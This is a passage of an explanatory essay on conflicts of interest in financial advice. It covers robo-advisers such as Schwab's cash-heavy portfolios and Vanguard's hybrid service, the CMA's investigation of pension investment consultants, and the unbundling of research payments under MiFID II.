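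The software then keeps the mix close to its target. Suppose a client starts with $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds. If shares rise by 20% and bonds stay flat, shares make up 64% of her $112,000. To get back to 60%, the software sells $4,800 of shares and buys bonds. A client who chases returns would be reluctant to make this trade herself, but with the software she doesn't have to agree to it or even notice it.

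At Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, a hybrid service, an algorithm draws up the plan and a human adviser explains it before the client decides whether to accept. Vanguard charges at most 0.30% a year, according to Rossi and Utkus (2024) in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*.

### Conflicts of interest that remain

Robo-advisers that charge a percentage of assets still lose income when a client withdraws money to repay a mortgage. At a fee of 0.25% a year, a $40,000 withdrawal reduces that income by only $100 a year. But a short questionnaire may not include a question about the mortgage, in which case the software cannot recommend repaying it.

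A fund company can also offer cheap advice and earn money from the funds it recommends. Hammond and Deschenes (2018) thought that firms would have to do this because they could not succeed by selling advice alone. Other income can come from affiliates, such as a bank that holds clients' cash.

Schwab, a large American broker, launched a robo-adviser with no advisory fee in 2015. Its portfolios held between 6% and about 30% in cash. Schwab's bank lent out this cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The SEC found that Schwab had told clients it set the cash level by a disciplined method for seeking the best returns. Schwab's own data showed that in most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk. In June 2022 Schwab agreed to pay $187 million ($52 million in repaid profits and interest and a $135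 million penalty) without admitting or denying the findings.

If a client has $100,000, including $10,000 in cash, and the bank earns two percentage points more on the cash than it pays her, the bank makes $200 a year. That is almost as much as the $250 she would pay with a 0.25% fee. She would also miss whatever the $10,000 could have earned in the market.

### Growth and closures

By February 2019, Schwab's service managed $37 billion, Betterment $16 billion and Wealthfront $11 billion, according to figures that Rossi and Utkus cite. The service with the hidden charge was therefore bigger than the two with visible fees combined. Some of its customers may have preferred "free" advice, but Schwab could also offer the service to its millions of brokerage customers.

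Vanguard's hybrid service held $115 billion, more than all other robo-advisers combined. Together, Vanguard and Schwab held about 80% of the assets of the five largest American services. Most of the money had gone to firms that already had customers, and most had gone to a service that included human advisers.

Start-up robo-advisers had to find their customers one at a time. At the end of 2017, Betterment had about 306,000 customers with $12 billion and Wealthfront had 171,000 with $9 billion, according to D'Acunto and colleagues. The average customer therefore had about $39,000 at Betterment and $53,000 at Wealthfront, so a 0.25% fee would bring in roughly $100 to $130 per customer a year. If advertising and sign-up bonuses cost $400 per customer, the firm would need three or four years of fees to recover that money, before covering any other expenses.

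Wealthfront has since grown a great deal, reporting 1.3 million clients and $88 billion in assets when it prepared to list its shares in 2025. But more than half of that money was in cash accounts, which attract savers with a good interest rate, so much of the growth is weak evidence of demand for portfolio advice.

Large banks have had less success. JPMorgan closed its robo-adviser in 2024, and Goldman Sachs transferred its digital investment accounts to Betterment the same year. UBS agreed in January 2022 to buy Wealthfront for $1.4 billion but abandoned the deal that September. JPMorgan and Goldman already had plenty of customers, so the cost of finding them cannot fully explain why the two banks gave up these services. A bank might also close a popular service because it makes too little money, or because the same clients would be worth more to its human advisers.

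Robo-advisers managed close to $2 trillion worldwide in 2025, according to a Statista estimate that Lambrecht and colleagues cite. This is far less than some people expected. A 2016 Deloitte report, cited in *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), estimated that the figure would be over $10 trillion within a decade.

### Who gained from robo-advice

D'Acunto and colleagues studied a free tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015. It took the shares a customer already owned, added up to 15 others, and calculated the mix with the best expected return for its risk. The customer could then make all the trades with one click. This one-click trading resembles the button suggested earlier for the German brokerage whose customers ignored its free advice.

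About 11,300 customers used the tool, or 4% of those who traded during the study. That is close to the 5% who accepted free advice in Germany. Users were richer and more active than other customers, and the typical user tried the tool only once.

The robo-adviser helped the least diversified customers most. Those with only one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Customers who already held more than ten gained little and traded more. Trading fees rose by about 15% across all users, so the brokerage earned more from them even though the tool was free.

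Three common biases also weakened. The tendency to sell winners more readily than losers fell by about 30%, the tendency to sell a portfolio's best performers by about 26%, and the tendency to buy shares that had just risen by only about 1%. Some of this improvement may be mechanical, because the trades the tool suggested should not reflect these biases.

People who start using a tool may be about to change their habits anyway. To allow for this, D'Acunto and colleagues compared customers who answered a call from the brokerage's staff promoting the tool and then used it with customers who missed such a call on the same day. The biases again fell among users, but their portfolios' volatility did not. The comparison is imperfect because the first group excludes customers who answered and declined the tool, while the second includes some who would have declined it.

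Vanguard's hybrid service made larger changes. Rossi and Utkus followed more than 55,000 clients who joined between 2015 and 2017 after managing their own money. The typical client had about $408,000. Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020.

| Average client's portfolio | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds | 46% | 81% |
| International funds | 11% | 31% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
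| Yearly fund charges | 0.23% | 0.10% |

After clients joined the robo-adviser, their portfolio risk fell by about 16% and their expected returns fell only slightly. Rossi and Utkus call these results descriptive because clients chose to join. But the algorithm set the new portfolios, so it almost certainly caused the changes in clients' holdings.

These clients paid more in total than before. A client with $400,000 pays $1,200 a year for advice and saves $520 on fund charges, a net increase of $680. The investors who stood to gain most were the most likely to join and the least likely to leave, whereas in Germany the customers with the worst results were less likely to accept free advice. Vanguard's clients may have found advice easier to accept because they already used a company known for index funds and did not have to make the trades themselves.

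### Advice with and without automatic trades

Lambrecht and colleagues separated the value of advice from the value of having software act on it. In 2022 they recruited 1,000 people in Britain to manage an imaginary £50 for ten weeks, and promised to pay 100 participants the final value of their portfolios. One group had no help, another received weekly recommendations, and a third group had software that made the recommended trades unless the participant overruled it.

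About 80% of each group signed up, so the offer of robo-advice neither attracted people nor put them off. This is a weak test of demand, since most people probably joined for the chance of being paid. Once the 742 who took part had started, the help made a large difference:

| Outcome | No advice | Advice only | Automatic trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks in which participants rebalanced in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
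| Participants entirely in the cash-like asset in week ten | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Average loss from poor choices | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

The loss measures how far each participant's choices fell short of the best strategy for someone with the same risk tolerance. Advice alone reduced the loss by £4.63, and automatic trades reduced it by a further £2.82. The difference in cash holdings is partly a result of the study's design, because the first two groups started entirely in cash and stayed there unless they acted.

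One of the four investments was a trap, because a mixture of the other three returned more in every outcome. Across three equally likely outcomes, the trap returned 120%, 120% and 36% of the stake, while the mixture returned 123%, 123% and 42%. Participants without advice put about 14% of their money into the trap, compared with 5% or 6% in the groups with advice. One participant wrote that it was "clearly the most attractive of the choices" and that he or she would overrule the software.

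Participants with automatic trades departed further from the recommendations after a week in which every risky investment lost money. Still, advice alone worked much better here than at the German brokerage. The participants had no portfolio of their own to defend, received a reminder every week, and had no reason to suspect the researchers were selling something.

### Explanations for modest uptake

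Minimum balances keep some people from using robo-advisers. Lambrecht and colleagues describe a study by Reher and Sokolinski in which more middle-class investors joined after a provider lowered its minimum. The cost of winning small customers also limits how many people hear about these services. Neither obstacle explains why only 4% of active customers used the free Indian tool, which the brokerage advertised heavily and promoted by telephone.

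The wish for a human adviser is probably more important. Rossi and Utkus surveyed Americans about why they use advisers, and Utkus described the results in a podcast interview, Rational Reminder's *Episode 336*. The main reasons were peace of mind, access to an expert and being able to delegate. Clients of traditional advisers valued investment management least, which is the part that robo-advisers automate.

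*Quantifying the investor's view on the value of human and robo-advice* (2022), Vanguard's survey of more than 1,500 American investors, found that over 90% of those with a human adviser would not consider switching to a digital one. Among robo-advised clients, 88% would consider a human adviser. Clients also believed that human advice added five percentage points a year to their returns, more than the three that Vanguard claims in its material for advisers. Vanguard has a commercial interest in these results, but they are also consistent with the success of its hybrid service.

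Distrust of algorithms is harder to separate from a preference for people. Greig and colleagues, who include a Vanguard employee, distinguish a lasting dislike of dealing with software, a low opinion of its ability, and uncertainty about how good it is. Uncertain clients react more strongly to bad results. Suppose two clients expect the service to return 4% and it loses 10%. The uncertain client weights her old estimate and the new result equally, so she now expects −3%. The more confident client gives the new result a weight of only one-tenth, so she expects 2.6% and has less reason to leave.

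Vanguard assigned clients to human advisers according to workload, which was close to random. Greig and colleagues found that clients whose advisers had a good record of keeping clients were about 23% less likely to quit in normal markets. Those advisers made a particular difference when markets were turbulent. The estimate for experienced clients was almost as large, at 21%. These clients had already seen how the algorithm performed, so the result suggests a continuing dislike of automation, but they might simply have liked their adviser. Every client in the study had a human adviser, so the study cannot show how clients would have behaved with software alone.

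Other research on trust in algorithms is mixed. Lambrecht and colleagues cite one experiment that found investors preferred delegating to an algorithm to delegating to a human, and another that found no strong preference.

Clients who don't know what they pay have little reason to look for a cheaper or less conflicted adviser. When Rossi and Utkus asked people what their adviser cost, 70% did not answer. The rest gave an average of 6.7% a year, and some said 90%. However, D'Acunto and colleagues cite a 2015 BlackRock survey in which people's main reasons for choosing robo-advisers included convenience, simplicity and not being pushed into products they didn't need. Some clients do care about conflicts, but convenience would have drawn many of the same people to robo-advisers.

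### Replacing the client's decision

Even rapid growth in robo-advisers would be weak evidence that people will pay to be contradicted, because most robo-advisers make decisions for clients instead of arguing with them. When the software sells $4,800 of shares after a good year, nobody tells the client that her enthusiasm for shares is misplaced, and she may end up with a sensible portfolio without changing any of her opinions.

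Vanguard's clients came closer to paying for candid advice. Before joining, they saw a plan that would typically replace much of what they had chosen, heard a human explain it, and agreed to pay. But many of them probably wanted to hand over the work, which Rossi and Utkus estimate saved them six hours a year.

According to Utkus, investors whose portfolios were already in good order were more likely to leave the service. They had their portfolios checked, found little to fix and went back to managing their own money. A firm that charges a yearly percentage of assets loses income by telling such investors that their portfolios need little change.

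## Investment consultants to pension funds and endowments

Many of the investors in the earlier cases could not see what advice cost them or tell good advice from bad. The boards of pension funds and endowments (the investment funds that support universities and charities) are better placed. They often oversee hundreds of millions of pounds, can call on lawyers and professional staff, and pay their advisers openly. They should therefore be the clients in finance most likely to pay for candid advice.

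Some boards are less formidable than this suggests. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority investigated the market in 2017 and 2018. In appendices to its final report, *Investment Consultants Market Investigation* (2018), the authority counted 2,802 British pension clients with less than £100 million each, averaging about £26 million. The 470 clients with more than £1 billion averaged £4.3 billion and held most of the money.

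### What consultants do

An investment consultant helps a board set objectives, then proposes how to divide the money between shares, bonds and other assets. For each type of asset, the board chooses between index funds and active managers. If it wants active managers, the consultant draws up a shortlist from its list of recommended funds, monitors the managers the board hires and suggests which to replace. Boards pay a retainer for regular work and separate fees for jobs such as a manager search (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, *Picking winners*, 2013).

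Consultants' fees are small relative to the assets they advise on. *Virtual Reality* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) estimates that consultants charge about 0.09% a year for funds below $70 million, or up to about $63,000, and 0.02% for funds of around $1 billion, or about $200,000.

Consultants mostly avoid the conflict of interest that commissions create, because the board, rather than the fund manager, pays them. But Jenkinson and colleagues mention scandals in which American consultants took payments from managers they recommended.

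About 82% of American public pension plans use consultants, compared with 50% of corporate plans. In Britain, the law requires pension trustees, who are often not investment specialists, to get written advice from someone qualified before they invest. A British board may therefore pay a consultant even if it does not value the advice.

### How recommended funds performed

Consultants do not publish their past recommendations, so Jenkinson and colleagues used yearly surveys in which consultants named the American share funds they recommended. An average of 29 consultants, with about 90% of the market between them, responded each year. The surveys covered 1999 to 2011 and about 1,900 funds a year, roughly a fifth of which had at least one recommendation.

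Boards acted on the recommendations. When a third of the consultants began recommending a fund, it grew by about $0.8 billion, or 10%, within a year as a result. But the average recommended fund returned 1 percentage point less per year than the average fund that no consultant recommended. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave larger funds more weight. Recommended funds were about five times as large as the others, and large funds tended to do worse. After adjusting for size, the researchers found no sign that the recommendations helped or harmed investors.

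Past returns had surprisingly little influence on consultants' recommendations. Moving from the bottom to the top of the performance rankings earned a fund half an extra recommendation. The same move earned six in the ratings of qualities such as clear decision-making and a consistent investment philosophy, and 1.2 in the ratings of service, such as useful reports. *Picking Winners* (2017), CFA Institute's digest of the published article, confirms the general pattern. However, the consultants supplied the ratings of these qualities and of service, so some who already liked a manager may have rated everything about that manager highly.

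Later studies used consultants' own records. The table converts the CMA's quarterly results to yearly ones.

| Study | Recommended funds compared with | Difference per year |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkinson and colleagues, 1999–2011 | American share funds that no consultant recommended | −1.0 points before managers' fees |
| Cookson and colleagues, 2006–2015 | Available funds in the same category | −0.2 points before managers' fees |
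| CMA, 2006–2015 | Market benchmarks | +0.9 points before managers' fees, +0.2 after |
| CMA, 2006–2015 | Active funds that consultants had not rated | +0.4 points before managers' fees, +0.3 after |

The 0.9-point gain is the only CMA result that chance cannot easily explain. But active funds of every kind in the CMA's data beat their benchmarks by 0.7 points before fees, so a board choosing among them at random would have had about three quarters of that gain.

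The CMA concluded that its test did not settle "one way or the other" whether consultants as a group added value by choosing funds. Judging by the reported margin of error, the true result after managers' fees could be anything from a loss of about 0.5 percentage points a year to a gain of about 0.8. A gain of even 0.2 points would cover a typical consultant's fee if most of the client's money were in recommended funds. Two of the nine consultants tested appeared to beat the market after fees, but luck could account for at least one of these successes.

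The CMA detailed several objections from consultants. Willis Towers Watson, one of the three largest firms, argued that if recommended funds beat the market only before fees, the problem was what managers charged, not consultants' ability to identify skill. Unrecommended funds did nearly as well, which weakens this argument.

A better objection is that shares made up almost 70% of the recommended funds in the test but only about 45% of pension portfolios, and consultants may do better with assets that are harder to research than shares. Consultants also argued that many trustees care more about limiting risk than raising returns. Cookson and colleagues found that recommended funds followed their benchmarks more closely than other funds did, but their returns were just as volatile.

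### What consultants said about their own record

Consultants' marketing is a useful test of their candour, because an honest account of these results would be awkward for a firm trying to win clients. Cookson and colleagues obtained three leading consultants' performance claims, and the calculations behind them, through the FCA. The firms claimed that their recommended funds beat the market by 1.64% to 2.51% a year, with a weighted average of 1.73%. The researchers' own estimate, measured against similar funds, was −0.20%.

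The consultants could make the funds they recommended look good without inventing numbers. They compared these funds with market benchmarks, which most active funds beat before fees. Some included returns from before a fund joined the database, although managers tend to submit a fund's past returns only when they are good. Some left out certain funds or whole categories of funds without a clear reason.

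Some consultants calculated their success rates using only funds that had stayed on their recommended list for a minimum period. Suppose a consultant recommends ten funds, five of which beat the market, and drops four of the losers along the way. Five of the remaining six are winners, so the consultant can advertise a success rate of 83% instead of 50%. One firm in the study claimed that 88% of its recommended funds beat their benchmarks over five years. In the researchers' own comparison, about 52% of the three firms' choices beat the median fund in their category.

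Funds that the consultants had told clients to leave beat their benchmarks by as much as the funds they recommended. A board also could not discount every claim by the same amount, because firms that made larger claims did not reliably have better records.

### Steering clients and the 2018 remedies

The CMA found that some trustees made little effort to choose or monitor their consultant. According to the CMA's *Serving UK pension schemes better* (2018), a summary of its final decision, trustees also struggled to get the information they needed to judge quality. They had plenty of alternatives, since no firm had more than 20% of the market. Censeo's *CMA Investigation into Investment Consultancy* (2019) adds that trustees tended not to set their consultants objectives and that some, especially at smaller schemes, did not consider switching.

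The CMA was more worried about fiduciary management, in which a firm makes the investment decisions for the board. Many consultants sell this service too, and half of the schemes that used it bought it from their existing consultant. The CMA found that consultants steered advisory clients towards their own service, and that some clients stayed when they could have had a better deal elsewhere.

Consultants had a strong incentive to recommend fiduciary management, because they earned more when a board handed its decisions over to them than when it bought only advice. British schemes spent £250 million on fiduciary management in 2017, about 0.15% of the £162 billion that the CMA recorded under such arrangements. Cookson and colleagues estimate that advice alone cost between 0.02% and 0.09%. Fiduciary management involves more work, so not all of the difference is profit.

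The remedies took effect through an order in June 2019:

- Trustees must invite competing bids before they first hand more than 20% of a scheme's assets to a fiduciary manager, as MoneyAge's *CMA’s final report finds schemes must run competitive tender* reports. Those who had already done so without competition had five years to hold a tender.
- Consultants must keep the marketing of fiduciary management separate from their advice.
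- Trustees must set objectives for their consultant.
- Firms must follow minimum standards when they report how their recommended funds have performed.

In Actuarial Post's *Hymans Robertson and KPMG respond to CMA report*, a partner at the consultancy Hymans Robertson welcomed the CMA's decision with a "sigh of relief" that it would not hold back innovation.

The CMA's online case record, *Investment consultants market investigation*, shows that the trustees' duties moved into pension regulations in October 2022, while the firms' duties remain in the order. As of late November 2026, it listed no review of whether the remedies had worked. The CMA had also recommended that the FCA oversee all of consultants' main activities, but in November 2022 the FCA was still telling members of Parliament about a "gap in regulation", according to Professional Pensions' *FCA warns of 'regulation gap' for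 investment consultants*.

### Why boards pay for recommendations

Trustees do not pay the consultant's fee themselves, but they may be personally blamed if an investment fails. A consultant's written recommendation is useful to them as protection from that blame, whether or not it raises returns. Jenkinson and colleagues cite evidence that the plans most sensitive to bad publicity were the most likely to use consultants. They also suggest that consultants may favour large, well-known managers because those choices are easier to defend afterwards.

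A consultant's approval would do little to protect a board from blame if everyone knew that the consultant approved whatever the board proposed. Boards that want this protection therefore have some reason to hire consultants who are willing to disagree with them, or at least appear to be.

Boards may instead be paying mainly for other services and getting fund recommendations as an extra. At least 70% of British schemes also buy advice on asset allocation and help with reporting from their main consultant. But many boards apparently think they are paying for good fund recommendations. In a 2011 survey of American plans, 27% said consultants added the most value in choosing managers, and the same share said asset allocation.

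They could easily be wrong, because even professional investors would struggle to check. Suppose a consultant's chosen funds really beat the alternatives by an average of 0.5 points a year, and the gap typically varies by 2 points from year to year. A board would need about 64 years of results to be reasonably sure this was not luck. Advice on choosing funds is therefore a credence good even for a large institution. Consultants make the problem worse by withholding their past recommendations while demanding full records from the managers they rate.

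Boards don't choose managers better without consultants. Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, studied 3,400 American plans. The plans hired managers after unusually good returns, which did not continue. If they had kept the managers they fired, they would have done no worse. Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2020), in *Choosing Investment Managers*, found that personal connections between a manager and the plan or its consultant also influenced hiring, without improving returns. A board might therefore reasonably pay for a consultant's opinion, even though such advice doesn't seem to have helped on average.

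The CMA's reporting standards offer a way to test these explanations. If boards had simply been unable to judge quality, they should have started moving to consultants with better records once the standards made comparison possible. If they mainly wanted protection from blame, the new figures should have made little difference.

### Asset allocation and Ennis's criticism

Consultants often say that their most valuable advice concerns asset allocation, the division of money between shares, bonds and other investments. Brinson, Hood and Beebower found in 1986 that the allocation policies of 91 large American pension plans explained more than 90% of the variation in each plan's returns over time. That figure mostly reflects how a fund full of shares rises and falls with the stock market, though people often cite it as evidence that allocation advice is valuable. In 2000, Ibbotson and Kaplan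 found that allocation policy explained only about 40% of the differences in returns between funds. Neither study tested whether consultants recommended good allocations.

Richard Ennis, the best-known critic of those allocations, is a former consultant. He co-founded EnnisKnupp, whose successor was the world's largest consultancy by assets in 2011. He criticizes the "endowment model", which Yale University made famous and which puts much of a fund's money into private equity (stakes in companies not listed on a stock exchange), hedge funds and property. These investments charge far higher fees than index funds.

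In a 2020 article in the *Journal of Portfolio Management*, Ennis compared institutions' returns with those of a simple mix of share and bond indexes that carried similar market risk. Over the decade to June 2018, American public pension funds trailed the mix by 1.0% a year and endowments by 1.6%. He attributed the shortfall mainly to cost. A 1.6% shortfall on a $1 billion endowment is $16 million a year, 80 times the consultant's estimated fee.

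Ennis also argues that boards rarely notice, because many funds measure themselves against custom benchmarks that are too easy to beat. The consultants and staff who recommend the investments usually help design those benchmarks, so if he is right, boards are paying people who in effect evaluate their own work.

Defenders of the endowment model reply that Ennis chose an unusually bad decade for it. American shares did exceptionally well after the 2008 crisis, so any fund that spread its money more widely was likely to fall behind. Laurence Siegel's "Don't Give Up the Ship", published in the same journal in 2021, argued for keeping the model. Defenders also point out that a few large endowments, including Yale's, had excellent long-run returns that are hidden in the averages, and that nobody knew in 2008 which simple mix would do best.

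The objection about timing is serious, and another study of the same years cannot resolve it. Dahiya and Yermack used tax filings from more than 28,000 American non-profits and also found that endowments underperformed by about 1% a year after adjusting for market risk, but their data begin in 2009. The argument about Yale is weaker, because a board that hires a consultant cannot expect to invest in the same private funds on the same terms. Boards also know in advance that costs will be high, but they cannot count on another exceptional decade for American shares.

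### Whether consultants contradict boards

Researchers have no recordings of what consultants say to boards, and they could not easily pose as a pension fund to hear the advice themselves. Existing records suggest that boards take the advice. Jones and Martinez, in a study that Jenkinson and colleagues describe, found that plans followed consultants' recommendations even when these conflicted with the plans' own expectations of a manager's performance. Boards also moved money towards funds with high recent returns, though consultants gave recent returns much less weight. So consultants probably do disagree with their clients about particular managers, and clients often defer to them.

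Disagreements of this kind pose little risk to the consultant, who keeps the same role when one manager replaces another and may earn an extra fee for the search. American public pension boards generally meet in public and publish minutes, so researchers could check whether boards were less likely to reappoint consultants who had opposed them on something larger, such as a move into private equity.

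Telling a board to hold only index funds would be the equivalent of telling a client to repay her mortgage. As Jenkinson and colleagues note, choosing between index funds takes little judgment and the managers need little monitoring, so a consultant who gave this advice would have much less work to do. Some consultants do recommend index funds for part of a portfolio, particularly for shares in large companies, where active managers find it hardest to justify their fees.

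Boards could afford to make up for the income a consultant would lose by recommending index funds. If Ennis's estimate is right, a board with $1 billion could pay its consultant ten times the usual $200,000 for that recommendation and recover the money in less than two months. Price is therefore probably not what stops large institutions from buying this advice.

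## Investment research priced separately under MiFID II

Fund managers, who sell advice themselves, also buy research from analysts at banks and brokers to help them choose investments. The analysts forecast companies' profits and recommend buying, holding or selling their shares. Managers are expert customers who can compare an analyst's forecasts with what happened. But until 2018, most European managers paid for research with their clients' money, and hardly anyone could see the price.

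### One trade, before and after

A broker charges commission for buying or selling shares on a fund's behalf, and the fund's investors bear the cost. Under the old arrangement, known as bundling or "soft dollars", the commission was higher than the cost of carrying out the trade, and the excess paid for research. Under a commission sharing agreement, the broker could pass some of the excess to other research firms. Fund managers therefore had a reason to choose brokers for their research even if others traded more cheaply, and to take more research than they would have bought with their own money.

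The EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, or MiFID II, took effect on 3 January 2018, when Britain was still a member. Managers could now pay for outside research only with their own money or from a research payment account, funded by a separate charge that their clients could see. Brokers had to price research and trading separately.

The table uses a £10 million share purchase as an example. It assumes trading costs 0.05%, research used to add 0.1%, and the manager spends a quarter less on research once it is priced separately. The last row shows an option Britain introduced in 2024.

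| Arrangement | Fund's investors pay | Manager pays | Spent on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled commission | £15,000 | nothing | £10,000 |
| Manager absorbs the cost | £5,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Research payment account | £5,000, plus a separate charge of £7,500 | nothing | £7,500 |
| Joint payment | £12,500, with the research cost identified | nothing | £7,500 |

The £7,500 is this trade's notional share of a yearly budget, because the rules for research payment accounts don't allow the charge to depend on how much the manager trades.

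If the manager absorbs the cost, investors save £10,000. Only £2,500 of this comes from buying less research, and the other £7,500 comes out of the manager's profits.

Evans, Gómez and Zambrana (2024), in *MiFID II Research Unbundling*, model why a hidden charge grows. Investors notice only a fraction, δ, of the commission. If a is the return above the market that the fund could earn on its first pound before costs, the broker's most profitable commission, as a share of the fund's assets, is:

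c = a/(2δ)

Investors who notice half of the commission therefore pay twice as much as investors who notice all of it. The manager earns the same fee income in both cases, and so has no financial reason to bargain the commission down or make it more visible.

### Managers absorb the cost and cut their budgets

Regulators let managers keep charging clients for research if the charge was visible, but almost none did. Evans and colleagues report that even Fidelity International, which had defended research payment accounts, gave up on them. They attribute managers' general reluctance to paperwork, the difficulty of dividing research costs between funds, and pressure from clients. End investors therefore rarely got to decide whether research was worth paying for.

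The FCA's *Implementing MiFID II*, a review carried out between July 2018 and March 2019, found that the 40 investment firms it surveyed had cut their budgets for outside share research by around 20% to 30%. The FCA estimated that investors in British-managed share portfolios in its sample saved about £70 million in the first half of 2018.

Managers held fewer, more focused meetings with analysts and paid less for written reports. Most said they could still get the research they needed. Markets Media, a trade news site, reported complaints from independent research firms that big banks were subsidising their research from other business. It also reported that Andrew Bailey, then head of the FCA, had promised to examine low-cost "all you can eat" packages. If the banks were selling below cost, a manager's willingness to pay the price is weaker evidence of how much the research was worth.

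### Fewer analysts, better forecasts

Three groups of researchers compared European companies with North American ones, which the rule did not directly affect. All three found that after the rule took effect, fewer analysts covered each European company and analysts' forecasts became more accurate.

Using data from 2014 to 2018, Guo and Mota (2021) found that coverage fell by 7.67% overall and by 10.74% for large companies, but changed little for small and medium-sized ones (IR Impact, *How Mifid II has increased competition and improved research quality*). Forecast errors fell by 18.02%. Less accurate analysts were more likely to leave, and those who stayed improved.

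Lang, Pinto and Sul (2019), in *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research*, found a larger fall in analyst coverage of about 10%, or 15% among companies that had some before the rule. The losses were mostly among medium and large companies, especially older, steadier ones that many analysts already forecast well. The remaining analysts followed fewer companies, forecast more items in each company's accounts and took longer over their work.

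*The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms* (Fang, Hope and colleagues, 2020) found that individual analysts became more accurate after the rule, and that share prices reacted more to their recommendations. The study followed the same analysts before and after the rule, which matters because average accuracy would rise when bad forecasters left, even if nobody else improved.

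Unlike the other two studies, Fang and colleagues found that small companies lost more coverage than large ones. The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. Fang's team looked at complete losses of coverage as well as averages. A company with one analyst can easily lose all its coverage, whereas a company with 20 is little affected by losing two. City, University of London, where one of the team worked, reported that about 300 companies had lost all their analysts.

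Managers also replaced some of the research they stopped buying. Fang and colleagues found that investment firms employed more analysts of their own after the rule took effect, and that these analysts asked more questions on companies' conference calls. Lang and colleagues, in a 2023 revision of their paper, found that brokers' more accurate and experienced analysts were especially likely to move to investment firms. So brokers seem to have lost some of their best analysts as well as some of their worst.

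### American investors may have paid instead

Many large fund companies run the same strategy in both the United States and Europe. American rules still allowed bundled commissions, so a manager could keep buying research through the American fund and also use it for the European one.

Evans and colleagues tested this in a paper presented at the American Economic Association's 2025 meeting. They studied 2,352 American funds from 2014 to 2019 and identified those with a European "twin", a fund run by the same team in the same style. After the rule took effect, the American twins' yearly commissions rose, relative to other American funds, by 0.033% of assets, or $330,000 on a fund of $1 billion. Per trade, the rise was 0.065% of the amount traded, which roughly doubled the average rate and would come to £6,500 on the £10 million purchase.

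The increase appeared only among funds that already paid for research through commissions. These funds did not trade more, and American funds with Canadian twins, which the rule did not affect, showed no similar increase. These checks make it likely that the rule caused the increase. The cost seems to have moved to where the rules were looser, as in India, where fund companies found other money to pay brokers after a ban.

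The FCA's review found no hidden payments through inflated commissions, and little routine sharing of research within international groups. The two findings can be reconciled because the FCA examined the trading costs of firms in Britain, and a team that runs both funds can use the same research for each without sending it to anyone else.

The paper's results on returns are harder to believe. American twins trailed similar funds by 1.12% a year after the rule, while European twins beat similar European funds by about 1%. Evans and colleagues argue that the twins bought less research in total than before, which hurt the American funds, but still had more than European funds without a twin. On a $1 billion fund, however, 1.12% is $11.2 million a year, about 34 times the extra commission. Research would have to be extraordinarily profitable to explain that, and the data cover only two years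 after the rule.

### The return of joint payments

Governments began to loosen the rules within a few years, mainly because they were concerned about research on smaller companies. In 2021 the EU let managers pay jointly for trades and research on companies worth up to €1 billion. This changed little, because firms didn't want to run two payment systems, according to Mondaq's *The New MiFID II Research Payment Framework*. Few firms used a British exemption for companies worth less than £200 million, either.

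A British government review in July 2023 then recommended a broader option. From August 2024 investment firms could make joint payments for research on companies of any size. The FCA's *Payment Optionality for Investment Research* (2024) requires firms that do so to set a research budget, identify the research cost separately, assess the value of the research every year, and tell clients what they spend. The FCA extended the option to fund managers in May 2025. It had seen some evidence that coverage of British companies was falling, but less evidence that unbundling was the cause.

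The EU removed its €1 billion limit in a 2024 directive, which member states had to apply from 6 June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) .../... amending Delegated Directive (EU) 2017/593* (2026), which contains the detailed rules, cites the continuing decline in research as the reason. Firms may now pay jointly or separately, but either way they must assess the quality of the research every year.

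Managers expected to use the new freedom quickly. In a July 2025 survey by the research data company Substantive Research, 87% of respondents predicted that clients would fund at least half of all research budgets within two years (Markets Media, *MiFID II Reversal As Europe Moves Back To CSAs*, 2025). Carrodus (2026), the company's chief executive, writes that a year later some smaller firms had switched but no large one had. Many large managers were ready, he says, but each was waiting for another to go first. He admits that the switch may never happen, and this is more credible because his company sells research pricing data and would probably gain from a switch.

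Managers' reluctance to switch suggests they doubt their clients would accept it. S&P Global's *Joint Payments and the Future of Research Funding* (2026) reports a webinar poll in which 57.1% named client acceptance as the biggest remaining obstacle. The published percentages are consistent with an audience of only about 35, and the event's host sells related services, but the result matches the large firms' behaviour. Carrodus told The TRADE, a trade magazine, that any effect on performance should be much larger than the added cost. If managers were confident of this and could convince their clients, switching first would carry little risk.

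### What the smaller budgets show

Oversupply explains much of the fall in spending. Brokers used to cover whole industries, including companies they had little to add about, because coverage attracted trades and nobody paid for reports individually. The cuts fell most heavily on well-covered companies and inaccurate analysts, as one would expect if buyers were dropping the least useful research.

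Research is also partly a public good, because it is hard to keep private. Suppose a report costs £40,000 to write and is worth £2,000 to each of 50 managers. It is worth £100,000 in total, but each manager may hope to learn its conclusion for free from a colleague or the share price. If only 15 pay, the report brings in £30,000, which doesn't cover its cost, so nobody writes it. Hiring more in-house analysts fits this explanation, since managers can keep their own analysts' conclusions to themselves.

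If research is a public good, the market as a whole should have become less well informed. Lang and colleagues found in 2019 that it had. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, and more news came out only when companies announced their results. But ESMA's *MiFID II research unbundling* (2020), a study of 8,000 companies, found no material evidence of harm. Companies may have made up for some of the lost research themselves. *The Effects of MiFID II on Voluntary Disclosure* reports that European companies gave investors more guidance about their earnings, particularly where analysts' research had shrunk.

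Managers may also have bought less research than was good for their clients, even if they judged its value correctly. If £10,000 of research adds £100,000 to a fund, a manager who pays for the research and charges 0.5% a year earns only £500 more each year, unless the better results attract new clients. Under bundling, clients paid the whole £10,000, so managers had an incentive to buy too much. Neither arrangement shows how much research the end investors would choose to buy, so the fall of 20% to 30% is a poor measure of how much they valued it.

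### Whether the surviving research was more candid

Unbundling should have made analysts less optimistic. Any investor can generate commission by acting on a recommendation to buy, but usually only those who own the share will act on a recommendation to sell. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that analysts at firms funded by trading alone were more optimistic than those at firms that also earned money by helping companies issue shares.

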